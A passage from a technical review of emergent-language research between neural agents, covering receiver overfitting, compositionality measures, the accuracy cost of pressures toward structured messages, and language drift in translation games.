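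The same protocol failed at what looks like an easier task. A new receiver given one message from a sender with a posdis of 0.92 could name the ball's elasticity level only 23% of the time, against 20% by chance. Kaszyński concludes that the language expresses comparisons rather than absolute values, but that can't be quite right, because each sender sees only one ball and has nothing to compare it with. If the elasticity symbol carried as much information as Kaszyński reports for compositional runs, a well-trained receiver should name the level at least 40% of the time. The receiver's training, rather than the language, may therefore have caused the failure.

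### Overfitting between sender and receiver

One candidate for the common cause is the overfitting between sender and receiver that Rita and colleagues identified. Their analysis starts from the best possible receiver for a given sender. If the sender uses message m for object x with probability π(m | x), and p(x) is how often x occurs, the ideal receiver assigns x the probability

ρ*(x | m) = p(x) π(m | x) / Σ p(x′) π(m | x′)

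where the sum covers all objects x′. This is Bayes' rule. An actual receiver assigns some other probability, ρ(x | m), and the loss of the reconstruction game then splits exactly in two:

loss = H(X | M) + average over messages of KL(ρ*(· | m) ‖ ρ(· | m))

The first term, the information loss, is the uncertainty about the object X that an ideal receiver still has after receiving the message M. It is zero if no two objects share a message. The second term, the co-adaptation loss, uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the actual receiver's probabilities are from the ideal receiver's. It is zero if they are the same.

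Suppose a sender uses one message equally often for the blue circle and the blue square. The ideal receiver gives each a probability of one half, so the information loss for this message is log 2, or 0.69. A receiver that assigns 90% to the circle and 10% to the square adds a co-adaptation loss of 0.51. The two losses add up to 1.20, which is the ordinary loss for these probabilities.

The receiver can reduce only the co-adaptation loss, while the sender can reduce both losses. Both losses can overfit. A language may be unambiguous for the training objects but ambiguous for others, or the receiver may interpret the training messages correctly but misread new ones.

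To find out which happens, Rita and colleagues trained agents on 4,000 of a million possible objects, each described by six attributes with ten possible values. Messages had up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of ten. The researchers estimated the information loss by freezing the sender and training a new receiver as well as possible, and attributed the rest of the original receiver's loss to co-adaptation. The information loss quickly approached zero on both training and test objects. The co-adaptation loss kept falling on training objects but rose on test objects, so the receiver had overfitted in how it read the messages.

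Accuracy on new objects fell by about 15 points when the researchers removed co-adaptation altogether, by reducing its weight in the sender's loss from the usual half to zero. A sender trained only to avoid ambiguity is not rewarded for choosing messages that a receiver can learn to read.

They then changed how the receiver trains. Normally it learns continuously alongside the sender. They instead replaced it with an untrained receiver after every sender update, and trained the new one either for a fixed number of steps or until its accuracy on a separate validation set stopped improving ("early stopping"). The receiver was undertrained with fewer than 50 steps and overfit with more than 250. The researchers also tried standard remedies that take less computation: dropout, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and removing layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals.

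| Receiver | Accuracy per attribute, new objects | Topsim | Co-adaptation loss, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous (standard) | 58% | 0.22 | 4.64 |
| Dropout | 64% | 0.24 | 4.86 |
| No layer normalisation | 70% | 0.24 | 4.68 |
| Weight decay | 72% | 0.25 | 4.29 |
| Weight decay, no layer normalisation | 87% | 0.30 | 2.12 |
| Early stopping | 95% | 0.39 | 1.10 |
| Best fixed number of steps | 95% | 0.42 | 0.97 |

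If errors on the six attributes were independent, raising accuracy per attribute from 58% to 95% would raise the share of objects with all six right from about 4% to about 74%. When Rita and colleagues applied weight decay to the sender instead of the receiver, accuracy rose only from 58% to 62% and topsim stayed at 0.22.

The last three rows fit their explanation well. The three rows before them fit less well, because accuracy rises by 6 to 14 points while topsim and the co-adaptation loss barely change. But the estimates of that loss are noisy, so a small improvement might not show.

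### What the fresh receivers show

The accuracy figures in that table come from fresh receivers. Rita and colleagues trained one on each finished language, to avoid penalising the language for overfitting by the receiver that had trained with its sender. This strengthens one part of their case, because the fresh receivers all train in the same way, so the differences in accuracy must come from the languages.

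It also means that they overstate how much the result contradicts the 2020 findings. They contrast their strong correlation between topsim and generalisation with the lack of one in Chaabouni and colleagues' experiment. But that experiment lacked the correlation for the original receivers and usually showed a strong one for new receivers. Both studies therefore support the view that structure helps new learners.

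Rita and colleagues instead attribute the missing correlation to a lack of variation, because their continuously trained pairs all had similar topsim and accuracy. That may be true of their own agents, but in the main 2020 setting, topsim varied widely among languages with almost equally high accuracy.

Chaabouni and colleagues' agents also trained on a much larger share of all objects, 90% compared with 0.4% for these agents. Co-adaptation may do much less harm when the training set covers almost all objects.

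The experiment also doesn't show which property made the languages easier to read. Topsim rose along with accuracy, but other properties may have changed as well, such as how consistently the sender uses its symbols. When the researchers varied the number of training steps, the results formed two branches, one for undertrained receivers and one for overtrained ones, so languages with the same topsim could differ in accuracy.

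Limiting overfitting improved generalisation on photographs without increasing topsim. The receiver had to pick one image out of 1,000. Rita and colleagues found that, with 2,123 training images of faces, early stopping raised accuracy on new faces from 39% to 69%, while topsim went from 0.32 to 0.30. With 8,492 images, accuracy rose from 67% to 80% and topsim went from 0.28 to 0.27. They take this as a sign that topsim misses the structure of languages about images. That is plausible, but the result fits equally well with the simpler explanation that less overfitting helps the agents generalise whether or not their language becomes more compositional.

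### Emergent languages and disentangled representations

Chaabouni and colleagues suggested making emergent languages more compositional by borrowing methods from research on disentangled representations. A representation is disentangled if each of its numbers corresponds to one factor of the input, such as an object's size or position. *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning* (Xu, Niethammer and Raffel, 2022) compared disentangled representations with emergent languages and found that pressure towards disentanglement made generalisation worse.

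The researchers used dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes that vary in size, rotation and position, and MPI3D-Real, a dataset of about a million photographs of a robot arm holding objects. They first trained networks to compress and reconstruct a tenth of the images without labels. They then froze these networks, trained a linear model on 500 labelled images to predict the factors, and tested it on new combinations of those factors.

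The disentanglement methods, β-VAE and β-TCVAE, compress each image into ten continuous numbers, and β sets the strength of a penalty meant to make those numbers independent. Raising β tended to raise the disentanglement scores but lowered accuracy on new combinations. In most cases β = 0, which removes the penalty, worked best. Only one of four disentanglement measures correlated positively with generalisation, and that correlation was weak and appeared only on the robot images.

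The emergent-language system replaces the ten numbers with a message of up to ten symbols. The next table compares it with a β-VAE at β = 0 on dSprites. Each cell gives accuracy for predicting categories, then R² for predicting quantities, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

| Input to the linear model | β-VAE, β = 0 | Emergent language |
|---|---|---|
| Network before the bottleneck | 84% / 0.84 | 91% / 0.85 |
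| The ten numbers, or the message | 71% / 0.63 | 39% / 0.10 |
| Network after the bottleneck | 98% / 0.74 | 99.9% / 0.98 |

A linear model performs very poorly on the messages but almost perfectly on the receiver's internal state after it reads them. A more flexible model learned to interpret 97% of its training messages correctly for the category task, but only 55% of messages for new combinations. The receiver that trained with the sender can therefore use the regularity that allows generalisation, but a model that did not train with the sender has much more difficulty finding it. An entangled code would likely produce this result, but a compositional code with variable word order could too.

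Xu and colleagues found that topographic similarity (topsim) correlated with generalisation at less than 0.5 on both datasets, and concluded that existing measures don't capture what makes a representation generalise. But they tested only nine combinations of vocabulary size and message length, and a true correlation of, say, 0.4 would not be negligible.

As in Kaszyński's study, capacity mattered. Accuracy on the robot images generally rose as channel capacity increased from 56 to 108 bits, although about 20 bits would give every image its own message. A compositional code would need only seven symbols from a vocabulary of 100, but the agents didn't find one. Training with randomly sampled symbols also helped, perhaps because the noise keeps the receiver from relying on exact messages.

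The two systems share their image-processing layers, but the language system uses recurrent networks and discrete symbols, while the other uses feed-forward networks and continuous numbers. The comparison therefore doesn't show that having a language caused the difference. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* later built on the same language system.

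The test may also have been fairly easy. The emergent-language system was almost as accurate on new combinations (99.94%) as on images it had already seen without labels (99.99%). With 32 positions in each direction, many "new" combinations differ from a training image only by a small shift. The task mainly tested how well the linear model could learn from 500 labels.

### An experiment that would isolate the cause

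To isolate the effect of structure, researchers need to vary the language while keeping capacity, networks and training the same. Kharitonov and Baroni do this for new receivers by using handwritten languages, but this leaves out the sender and the process by which two agents adapt to each other.

A suitable set of languages is easy to construct from language A, which sends colour and then shape, by shifting the colour symbol by some amount for certain shapes. In the nine-object world, adding 1 to the colour symbol for triangles changes the red triangle from 02 to 12, the green one from 12 to 22 and the blue one from 22 to 02. Every message still occurs exactly once, but the first symbol no longer has a fixed meaning. Shifting the colour symbol for more shapes makes the language more entangled. Shifting the second symbol by an amount that depends on the first then entangles the second position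 too. A receiver can always reverse both steps.

The experiment could run as follows:

1. Teach identical senders and receivers one of these languages, using the training objects only, and give every pair the same amount of practice together.
2. Train half the receivers continuously, and use early stopping for the other half.
3. Measure posdis again at the end, since the agents may have changed their language.
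4. Test each original pair on new combinations, then train a fresh receiver for each sender and test that as well.

If structure itself improves generalisation, the more compositional languages should do better under both kinds of training, for original pairs as well as fresh receivers. If overfitting is the common cause, early stopping should help with every language, and the languages should generalise about equally well under the same training. An advantage only for fresh receivers would mean that compositionality mainly helps new learners.

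If the entangled languages did poorly, the cause might be that their rules were handwritten. Such rules may be harder for networks than ones they develop themselves, as the arithmetic of language B was. The experiment should therefore include languages copied from successful pairs, such as the entangled one from 2020, and keep message length and vocabulary the same in every condition.

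## What pressure toward compositional structure costs in accuracy

Researchers rarely hand agents a finished language. More often they change the training so that agents are more likely to develop a compositional one, for example by narrowing the channel, adding noise to it, replacing agents or rewarding structure directly. Such a pressure can produce the structure it was meant to produce and still leave the agents worse at their task. Its price in accuracy is

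price = task score without the pressure − task score with it

where the networks, the data, the channel and the amount of training stay the same. If accuracy falls from 95% to 92%, the price is 3 points. If it rises to 97%, the price is −2 points, and the pressure has paid for itself. For studies that report an error instead of a score, the subtraction runs the other way.

Pressure toward compositional structure can also have drawbacks other than lower accuracy. Rita and colleagues' best training method, which repeatedly replaces the receiver, takes far more computation than ordinary training. Compositional messages may also have to be longer. With a vocabulary of 15, five symbols are enough to tell 480,000 images apart, but a code with a separate position for each of six attributes needs at least six. If a researcher lengthens the messages to fit such a code, accuracy may not fall, but each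 message uses more symbols.

### Why the price may disappear on new inputs

Suppose training minimises the task loss L plus a penalty R for unstructured messages, with a weight β that sets the strength of the pressure:

total loss = L(w) + β × R(w)

Let w be the weights of both networks, w₀ the weights with the lowest possible task loss on the training objects, and w₁ the weights that minimise the total. Since L(w₀) is the minimum task loss, L(w₁) can't be lower. A strict limit, such as a smaller vocabulary, can't lower the minimum either, because it only removes options. So no pressure can improve the best attainable training score.

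Pressure toward compositional structure doesn't have to lower the best attainable score. Language A for the nine objects is perfectly compositional and achieves full accuracy. The best score falls only if every compositional code loses some accuracy, for instance because the channel is too narrow or because the task depends on details that the attributes leave out. Training seldom finds the best weights, so the pressure can also raise or lower accuracy by making a good code easier or harder to find.

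The inequality doesn't apply to new inputs. The weights w₀ are best for the training objects and may encode a memorised list. A pressure that rules out such lists can lower training accuracy while raising accuracy on new objects. When Ren and colleagues replaced both agents in each generation, training accuracy stayed the same but accuracy on new objects rose by 71 points.

### Narrow channels and small agents

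A channel can be wide enough for an arbitrary code but too narrow for a compositional one. Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, give the example of five shapes and five colours, with messages made of binary digits. Five digits are enough to number the 25 objects, since 2⁵ = 32. A compositional code needs six digits, three for the shape and three for the colour, because two digits can distinguish only four values. However, the agents then have to remember 10 entries instead of 25.

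The objects in their experiment had six attributes with ten values each. A million objects need at least 20 digits, and a fully compositional code needs 24, four for each attribute. With 23 digits, one attribute has to make do with three, which can distinguish only eight of its ten values. This sets an upper limit on how often the receiver can get the whole object right:

| Binary digits | Best arbitrary code | Best compositional code |
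|---|---|---|
| 24 | 100% | 100% |
| 23 | 100% | 80% |
| 22 | 100% | 64% |
| 21 | 100% | 51% |
| 20 | 100% | 41% |

The price of insisting on a compositional code is thus 59 points in the tightest channel, and four more digits remove it completely.

In practice, no model learned the task with 20 digits. Larger models could learn it with fewer digits than smaller ones needed, but doing so with fewer than 24 requires a code that mixes attributes. With 24 digits, the best runs at every model size except the smallest (about 72,000 parameters) reached perfect training accuracy.

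Resnick and colleagues expected large models to memorise, and thought that limiting their size would push them towards compositional structure. One run with 971,400 parameters did memorise, scoring 100% in training and 0% on combinations it had not seen. But they found no size, up to about 1.5 million parameters, above which models usually memorised, and smaller models sometimes failed to learn the task at any message length. Limiting the agents' size therefore caused some runs to fail, while the memorisation it was meant to prevent was rare.

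### Noise in the channel

Kuciński, Kołodziej and colleagues (2021), in *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases*, prove that noise in the channel can favour compositional codes. They assume that a message has as many symbols as there are attributes, and that the alphabet has as many letters as there are values. Each symbol has probability ε of being randomly changed on its way to the receiver, and the loss increases with the number of attributes the receiver gets wrong. Unless ε is extremely high, a lossless code then has the lowest expected loss if and only if it is compositional.

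Languages A and B illustrate the reason. With ε = 0.1, noise has these effects on a message of two symbols:

| Symbols changed | Probability | Wrong attributes in A | Wrong attributes in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 0 | 0 |
| One | 18% | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 1% | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.20 | 0.37 |

A single wrong symbol causes an error in one attribute in A but in both in B. This gives A an advantage only if the agents get partial credit. If only a completely correct object counted, both languages would succeed 81% of the time, and noise would give the agents no reason to prefer A.

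The experiments used images with four shapes and four colours, and messages of two symbols from an alphabet of five, with 100 runs at each noise level. Average topsim was 0.79 without noise and peaked at 0.87 with a noise level of 0.1. Accuracy was 97% without noise and declined as noise increased, slowly at first and then faster. Kuciński and colleagues call this a trade-off between compositionality and accuracy.

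The individual runs suggest that the more structured codes were more accurate, contrary to what that description implies. With a noise level of 0.16, topsim averaged 0.96 in the 47 runs that exceeded 90% accuracy. (No pair of agents could be that accurate with so much noise in the channel, so the researchers probably switched it off for the test.) Above a noise level of 0.1, the runs also began to split into a group with high topsim and a group with mediocre topsim, and accuracy changed in a similar way. The average loss of accuracy under noise therefore seems to come from runs in which training failed, rather than from any weakness of the structured codes.

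The structure led to little generalisation. When Kuciński and colleagues trained agents with a noise level of 0.1 and left out four of the 16 combinations, the messages for those four didn't follow the pattern of the others. Agents usually generalise badly in worlds this small, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of noise in larger ones.

The researchers acknowledge that noise might even favour entangled codes when messages are longer. If language A had a third symbol for the sum of the two values, the receiver could detect any single error, but that symbol would depend on both attributes.

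### CELEBI

In *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025), Rafael Elberg and colleagues presented CELEBI, a method that combines three pressures. The sender receives an image through a pretrained network with fixed weights and writes ten symbols from a vocabulary of 15. The receiver has to reproduce the image. The task error is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and reconstructed images.

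Training alternates between an interaction phase, in which sender and receiver train together, and an imitation phase, in which a new sender learns from the old one, as in other forms of iterated learning.

1. Progressive decoding applies to the interaction phase. The receiver produces an image after every symbol instead of waiting for the whole message:

   interaction loss = average over images x of (1/C) × Σ λⁱ × MSE(x, R(S(x)[i]))

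C is the message length, S(x)[i] is the first i symbols of the sender's message, R is the receiver, and the sum runs over i from 1 to C. The sum includes early reconstructions, which rewards the sender for putting information near the start of the message. A larger λ gives the later reconstructions more weight.

2. Final-state imitation replaces the usual imitation of messages:

   imitation loss = average over images x of d(R*(S*(x)), R*(S′(x)))

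S* and R* are the frozen old sender and receiver, S′ is the new sender, and d is the distance between two images. The new sender can use any message that the old receiver turns into the same final image. This passes less of the old code to the next generation, which tightens the bottleneck.

3. Pairwise distance maximisation adds a term to the imitation loss:

   β × (1/N²) × Σ sim(S′(xᵢ), S′(xⱼ))

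N is the number of images in a training batch, the sum runs over all pairs of them, and sim measures how similar two messages are, position by position. Reducing this term makes the messages more varied.

The third term doesn't itself favour compositional codes, because languages A and B use the same nine messages and so have the same average distance between messages. Elberg and colleagues use the term to make new senders try out more codes, and expect the other pressures to select the structured ones.

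They tested the method on two sets of images. Shapes3D has 480,000 computer-generated scenes that vary in six attributes, and MPI3D has about a million images of a robot arm that vary in seven. Every value of every attribute appears in training, but some combinations appear only in the test set. Each cell of the table gives topsim, then the error of the final reconstruction, averaged over ten runs.

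| Training | Shapes3D | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|
| No added pressure | 0.244 / 0.212 | 0.133 / 0.015 |
| Progressive decoding | 0.270 / 0.238 | 0.137 / 0.015 |
| Ordinary imitation of messages | 0.257 / 0.200 | 0.135 / 0.016 |
| Final-state imitation | 0.283 / 0.176 | 0.156 / 0.020 |
| All three | 0.292 / 0.194 | 0.153 / 0.020 |

With all three pressures, the error is 8% lower than without them on Shapes3D, but about a third higher on MPI3D. According to the paper's abstract, reconstruction is better than with earlier discrete methods on both datasets, but the paper's figures for MPI3D don't support that.

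Progressive decoding alone raises the error on Shapes3D from 0.212 to 0.238, possibly because training no longer concentrates on the final image. The final reconstruction accounts for only a tenth of the loss when λ is 1, and about a third when λ is 1.5, the value in the combined method.

Progressive decoding does give the receiver information earlier in the message. Elberg and colleagues count how many symbols the receiver needs before the error drops below a fixed threshold. On Shapes3D, this number fell from 10 to 7.5 with progressive decoding and to 7.0 with all three pressures. The drop is partly due to the measure, because a receiver that was never trained on incomplete messages will do badly with them. The sender also still writes all ten symbols.

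Final-state imitation alone had the lowest error on Shapes3D and the highest topsim on MPI3D. On Shapes3D, the full method raised topsim by only 0.009 over final-state imitation and increased the error from 0.176 to 0.194.

### How firm the CELEBI figures are

The significance tests for topsim and reconstruction error compare individual components with each other or with a baseline, but never compare the full method with no pressure at all. Two of the tests also disagree with the table. On Shapes3D, progressive decoding lowers the error by 0.022 (p = 0.07) in the test but raises it by 0.026 in the table. The comparison between pairwise distance maximisation and a rival method has the same problem. Either the tests or the table must contain a mistake, so it is uncertain whether the pressure raises or lowers the error on Shapes3D.

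The strongest evidence that pressure toward compositional structure reduces accuracy comes from final-state imitation on MPI3D. Compared with ordinary imitation, it raised topsim by about 0.02 (p < 0.001) but also raised the error from 0.016 to 0.020 (p = 0.02).

All the gains in topsim are small. The full method added 0.048 on Shapes3D and 0.020 on MPI3D, and the resulting languages are still far from compositional. In 2020, agents in Chaabouni and colleagues' main setting reached a topsim of 0.64 without any special pressure, although they received attributes instead of images. CELEBI therefore estimates the accuracy lost for a small increase in structure, and the loss for a fully compositional language could be quite different.

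It isn't even clear that the languages became more regular on both datasets. An appendix applies Conklin and Smith's four measures of variation, which are lower for more regular languages:

| Measure | Shapes3D, no pressure | Shapes3D, all three | MPI3D, no pressure | MPI3D, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonymy | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Homonymy | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Word-order freedom | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
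| Entanglement | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

All four measures of compositionality improved on MPI3D, where the error rose, and three of the four got worse on Shapes3D, where it fell. This would fit a trade-off between compositionality and accuracy, but two datasets are too few to tell. Elberg and colleagues see no clear trend in these figures, and argue that the measures are too narrow for a channel with so many spare messages.

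### The cost of discrete messages

A symbolic message may lose information that continuous numbers would keep, whether or not the symbols are compositional. Elberg and colleagues compared their messages with continuous representations from β-VAE and β-TCVAE, disentanglement methods that Xu and colleagues also used. For each type of representation, they trained a small network on 1,000 examples to predict an image's attributes from it. The table gives the network's accuracy for categories and its error for quantities such as position.

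| Input | Shapes3D, accuracy | Shapes3D, error | MPI3D, accuracy | MPI3D, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 70.2% | 2.46 | 58.1% | 21.8 |
| β-TCVAE | 72.1% | 2.38 | 58.2% | 21.9 |
| Messages, no added pressure | 34.3% | 3.17 | 52.9% | 16.0 |
| Messages, CELEBI | 45.3% | 2.93 | 54.2% | 14.8 |

On Shapes3D, ordinary emergent messages (third row) are 36 to 38 points less accurate than the continuous representations. The structural pressures raise accuracy by 11 points, leaving CELEBI's messages 25 to 27 points below the continuous representations. On MPI3D, the change to messages lowers accuracy by about 5 points and the pressures raise it by 1, a difference that just misses significance (p = 0.06). For quantities on MPI3D, ordinary messages are already better than continuous representations, and the pressures improve them further.

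These figures don't isolate how much accuracy is lost to discreteness either, because the discrete method used a frozen image network, while the continuous methods trained theirs together with the representation. Limited message capacity is unlikely to explain the gap, since ten symbols from a vocabulary of 15 can carry 39 bits, and 19 bits are enough to give every image in Shapes3D a unique number.

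A more likely problem is that 1,000 examples are too few for an outsider to learn the code. Xu and colleagues similarly found that a linear model failed on the messages but did almost perfectly on the receiver's internal state. The receiver that trained with the sender may therefore lose much less accuracy than an outsider. A cleaner test would give the same frozen image network to two senders, one transmitting numbers and the other symbols, train each with its own receiver, and only then add the structural pressures.

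It is also not obvious that compositional structure produced the 11-point difference, because a standard disentanglement score for the messages rose only from 0.108 to 0.112 on a scale that runs to 1. The new senders may have used their symbols more consistently, which would also make the code easier to learn from few examples.

### When a pressure pays for itself

Several experiments from earlier sections can also help estimate the accuracy lost to pressure toward compositional structure, although not all of them kept everything else fixed. In the table, "match" is the share of word uses that fit a one-to-one pairing of words and concepts.

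| Pressure | Structure, without → with | Accuracy, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping for the receiver (Rita and colleagues) | Topsim 0.22 → 0.39 | 58% → 95% per attribute, new objects |
| Concept training, coloured shapes (Carmeli and colleagues) | Match 0.47 → 1.00 | 26% → 99%, new phrases |
| Concept training, QR codes (Carmeli and colleagues) | Match 0.17 → 0.17 | 98% → 95%, new phrases |
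| Networks of 250 units instead of 800 (*Information Structure in Mappings*) | Topsim 0.14 → 0.21 | 81% → 73%, unusual combinations |
| Channel noise of 0.1 (Kuciński and colleagues) | Topsim 0.79 → 0.87 | 97% → somewhat lower |
| Pressure for efficient messages (Kaszyński) | Posdis 0.31 → 0.17 | 78% → 70%, new combinations |

Both large gains came where agents had done badly on new inputs without the pressure, while agents that were already doing well gained nothing and sometimes lost accuracy. This is partly because a pair at 98% has little room to improve. It also fits the idea that these pressures work by preventing overfitting, which would mean they do little for agents that don't overfit. Iterated learning in Kaszyński's study is an intermediate case, since it made more of the languages compositional but left average accuracy unchanged.

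In the last row, pressure for efficiency made Kaszyński's languages less compositional as well as less accurate, even though efficiency might seem to favour structure. Elberg and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why rewarding brevity alone can push agents away from compositional codes. The shortest lossless code packs the attributes together, whereas a compositional code often needs extra symbols, as it did with six attributes and a vocabulary of 15.

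Researchers can also reward structure directly, as in two 2023 studies described by Bailey and colleagues. Vithanage and colleagues added loss terms that reward an approximation of topsim and the mutual information between symbols and concepts. Their agents needed fewer training examples and more consistently generalised well, especially when vocabularies were small or data were limited. In a simulated environment with several tasks, Hazra and colleagues rewarded informative symbols and messages that influenced the receiver's actions. This improved compositionality and success with new combinations.

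In both studies, pressure toward compositional structure improved accuracy on new inputs, but the training relied on knowing the concepts behind each input. This is easy when researchers generate the inputs from a list of attributes, but much harder with photographs.

These losses in accuracy were also measured in small systems. Most of the senders that Bailey and colleagues surveyed have fewer than 5.6 million parameters, the size of an image network designed to run on a phone, and a CELEBI run takes 15 to 50 minutes. Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues warn that methods that improve compositionality on toy problems may have no effect, or even be a hindrance, in more realistic ones.

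## What human-readable messages cost in accuracy

A message is "readable" here if a person can act on it without first learning what its symbols stand for. A compositional message isn't necessarily readable. In language A for the nine objects, 02 means "red triangle", but nobody could tell that from the message alone. Someone who knows only that the code is compositional still has 72 possible dictionaries to choose from.

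In *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) show how much an agent trained on compositional languages still has to learn when it hasn't learned the target language's words. Their objects had six attributes with ten values each, and the target language had its own word for each of the 60 values. They wrote 50 other equally compositional languages that assigned the words differently and put the attributes in a different order. They trained an agent on all 50, then taught it the target language from examples. To reach 95% accuracy, it needed three times as many examples as an agent derived from 50 agents that had started with examples of the target language.

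In principle, the first agent could have worked out that every word has a single meaning and then just learned what each word means. Lowe and colleagues point out that current fine-tuning methods don't do this, so the factor of three partly reflects how the agent learns.

The agents' words may also not match human concepts. *Concept best matching* measures how well they match, but even a perfect score only means that someone could write a dictionary translating the words into those concepts. The review *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an attempt to stop agents from naming features such as background colour or brightness. The sender saw one picture of a dog, and the receiver had to find a different picture of a dog. Purity, which measures how consistently each symbol refers to one human category, rose slightly but reached only 45%.

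In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016), the sender played a referential game and also learned to label images with their usual names. The agents still communicated perfectly, and many of their symbols now corresponded directly to labels. Making the messages more readable did not reduce accuracy here, but the receiver only had to tell two images apart, and one noun is often enough for that.

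### Language drift

Recent papers give different impressions of whether human-readable messages reduce task performance. *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a "fundamental trilemma" between task performance, efficient communication and human interpretability, which its method is meant to resolve. Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that agents trained to describe their observations in human language outperform agents with emergent languages on various tasks.

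How much accuracy agents lose by using human-readable messages depends partly on the comparison. Researchers can compare these messages with a code that agents invent from scratch, or with a human language that has changed as agents trained on task reward alone. In the second case, the agents' scores rise while their messages lose their grammar and ordinary meaning, which is called language drift.

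Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured both changes in a translation game. One agent reads a French sentence and writes an English message, and a second agent translates the message into German. Both agents first learned translation from a collection of talks. They then trained together on image captions, with the first agent rewarded only for the quality of the German.

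The German translation gives the task score and the English message gives the language score. Both scores use BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Task (German BLEU) | Language (English BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 16.3 | 27.2 |
| English agent frozen, German agent trained | 22.4 | 27.2 |
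| Task reward only | 24.5 | 12.4 |
| Task reward and grounding | 26.2 | 14.2 |
| Task reward and language model | 27.7 | 23.6 |
| Task reward, language model and grounding | 28.1 | 24.8 |

Training on task reward alone raised the German score by 8 points and more than halved the English score. The English messages repeated words and became ungrammatical. One pair of agents used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where the reference had "child", although no training text used the word that way. The German agent could still translate "punk" as "Kind" (child) because it had learned the new meaning along with its partner.

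The two constraints in the last rows add terms to the English agent's reward:

reward = log p(German | message) + β₁ × log p(message) + β₂ × log p(image | message)

The first term is the task reward. The second comes from a language model and is high when the message is plausible English. The third comes from a network that matches captions to images and is high when the message fits the picture that the French sentence describes. The weights β₁ and β₂ set how strong the constraints are.

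A language model alone can't preserve meaning. Lee and colleagues give the example of agents that agree to say "democracy is a political system" when they mean two elephants and a lion. The sentence is good English, but it would mislead a reader. The grounding term penalises such agreements because the sentence doesn't match the picture.

With both constraints, the German score was 3.6 points higher than with task reward alone. A readable language can therefore accompany a better task score, but the constraints also added new information. The language model in the last row was trained on Wikipedia articles and two large sets of image captions, and the grounding network was trained on captioned photographs.

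### Keeping the language while learning the task

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, used the same game to compare two methods that need no language model or images. The first, supervised self-play, mixes training on the task with continued training on human translations:

loss = task loss + α × supervised loss

A larger α keeps the messages closer to human English. The second method, seeded iterated learning, works in cycles:

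1. Copy the current agents and train the copies on the task for a while, which lets their English begin to drift.
2. Have the copied sender write messages for many inputs.
3. Train the original sender briefly to imitate those messages.
4. Let the original receiver adjust to the updated sender, and start again.

The brief imitation step is the bottleneck from iterated learning, but each new sender starts from its predecessor's weights instead of random ones, so it retains the English already learned.

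| Training | Task (German BLEU) | Language (English BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 15.7 | 29.4 |
| English agent frozen | 22.0 | 29.4 |
| Task reward only | 27.1 | 14.5 |
| Task reward only, message length limited | 26.9 | 23.4 |
| Supervised self-play, α = 0.1 | 27.4 | 19.2 |
| Supervised self-play, α = 1 | 27.4 | 29.7 |
| Supervised self-play, α = 5 | 24.6 | 30.8 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.3 | 29.4 |

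Lu and colleagues conclude that supervised self-play has an inherent trade-off between English and German scores, but their results show one only when α is high. Raising α from 0.1 to 1 improved the English score by more than 10 points and barely lowered the German score. Raising it to 5 added one more point in English but lowered the German score by nearly three.

Seeded iterated learning had the best German score and kept the English at its original level. It also preserved the messages' meaning. In a test of this, a separate network used the messages to find the described image among 20. It succeeded 22% of the time, the same as before joint training, compared with 10% for messages produced after training on task reward alone.

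Even so, the method seems to limit task performance to some extent by keeping the agents' messages close to English. When the researchers stopped the cycles partway and continued with ordinary task training, the language score fell sharply while the task score kept rising.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, agents started with a perfectly compositional language that they had learned from only ten objects, then practised the task on 30 more. Each object had five attributes with five possible values each. All the methods reached 100% on the practised objects, but on the roughly 3,100 others, seeded iterated learning had clearly the highest task score and also the highest language score. The particular choice of words can't matter to a network, so the benefit presumably came from keeping the language regular.

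A follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), found that supervised self-play can collapse late in training and that seeded iterated learning makes the agents worse at predicting human text. It combined the two methods to reduce both problems.

The order of training also matters. Lowe and colleagues found that agents learned a target language best when they trained on all the human examples before practising with each other. This is evidence against the common approach in emergent-language research of letting agents invent a code first and translating it into human language later.

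In a simple case with ten words, an agent that had learned the first four from examples could use practice to find sensible meanings for the rest, because the known words already ruled out some possibilities. An agent that started by inventing its own code had to unlearn parts of it. After correction, it used different words for the same thing and no longer solved the task.

In a harder game with English captions, agents did poorly when they learned from human examples once and then practised the task. They did better when they alternated between the two. Each round of practice usually made them worse with English captions, but the next round of examples improved them by more than they had lost. Alternating also worked better than learning from examples alone, with both 1,000 and 10,000 captions. Some practice on the task can therefore help agents understand human language, provided they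 keep returning to human examples.

### Accuracy with human partners

The experiments described so far measure readability by comparing messages with reference texts. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) also had people play the receiver. In its game, the sender describes one of two similar cartoon scenes and the receiver has to pick the right one, so random guessing succeeds half the time.

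They compared several ways of training the sender. One sender invented its own code. Another learned only to write captions and ignored the second scene. Two other kinds learned to write captions, but the task reward also changed how they wrote. The "rerankers" generated 20 captions with a frozen caption writer and used the reward only to learn which one to send. The best reranker, called the noisy-channel reranker, combines how likely a caption is with an estimate of how a listener would interpret it.

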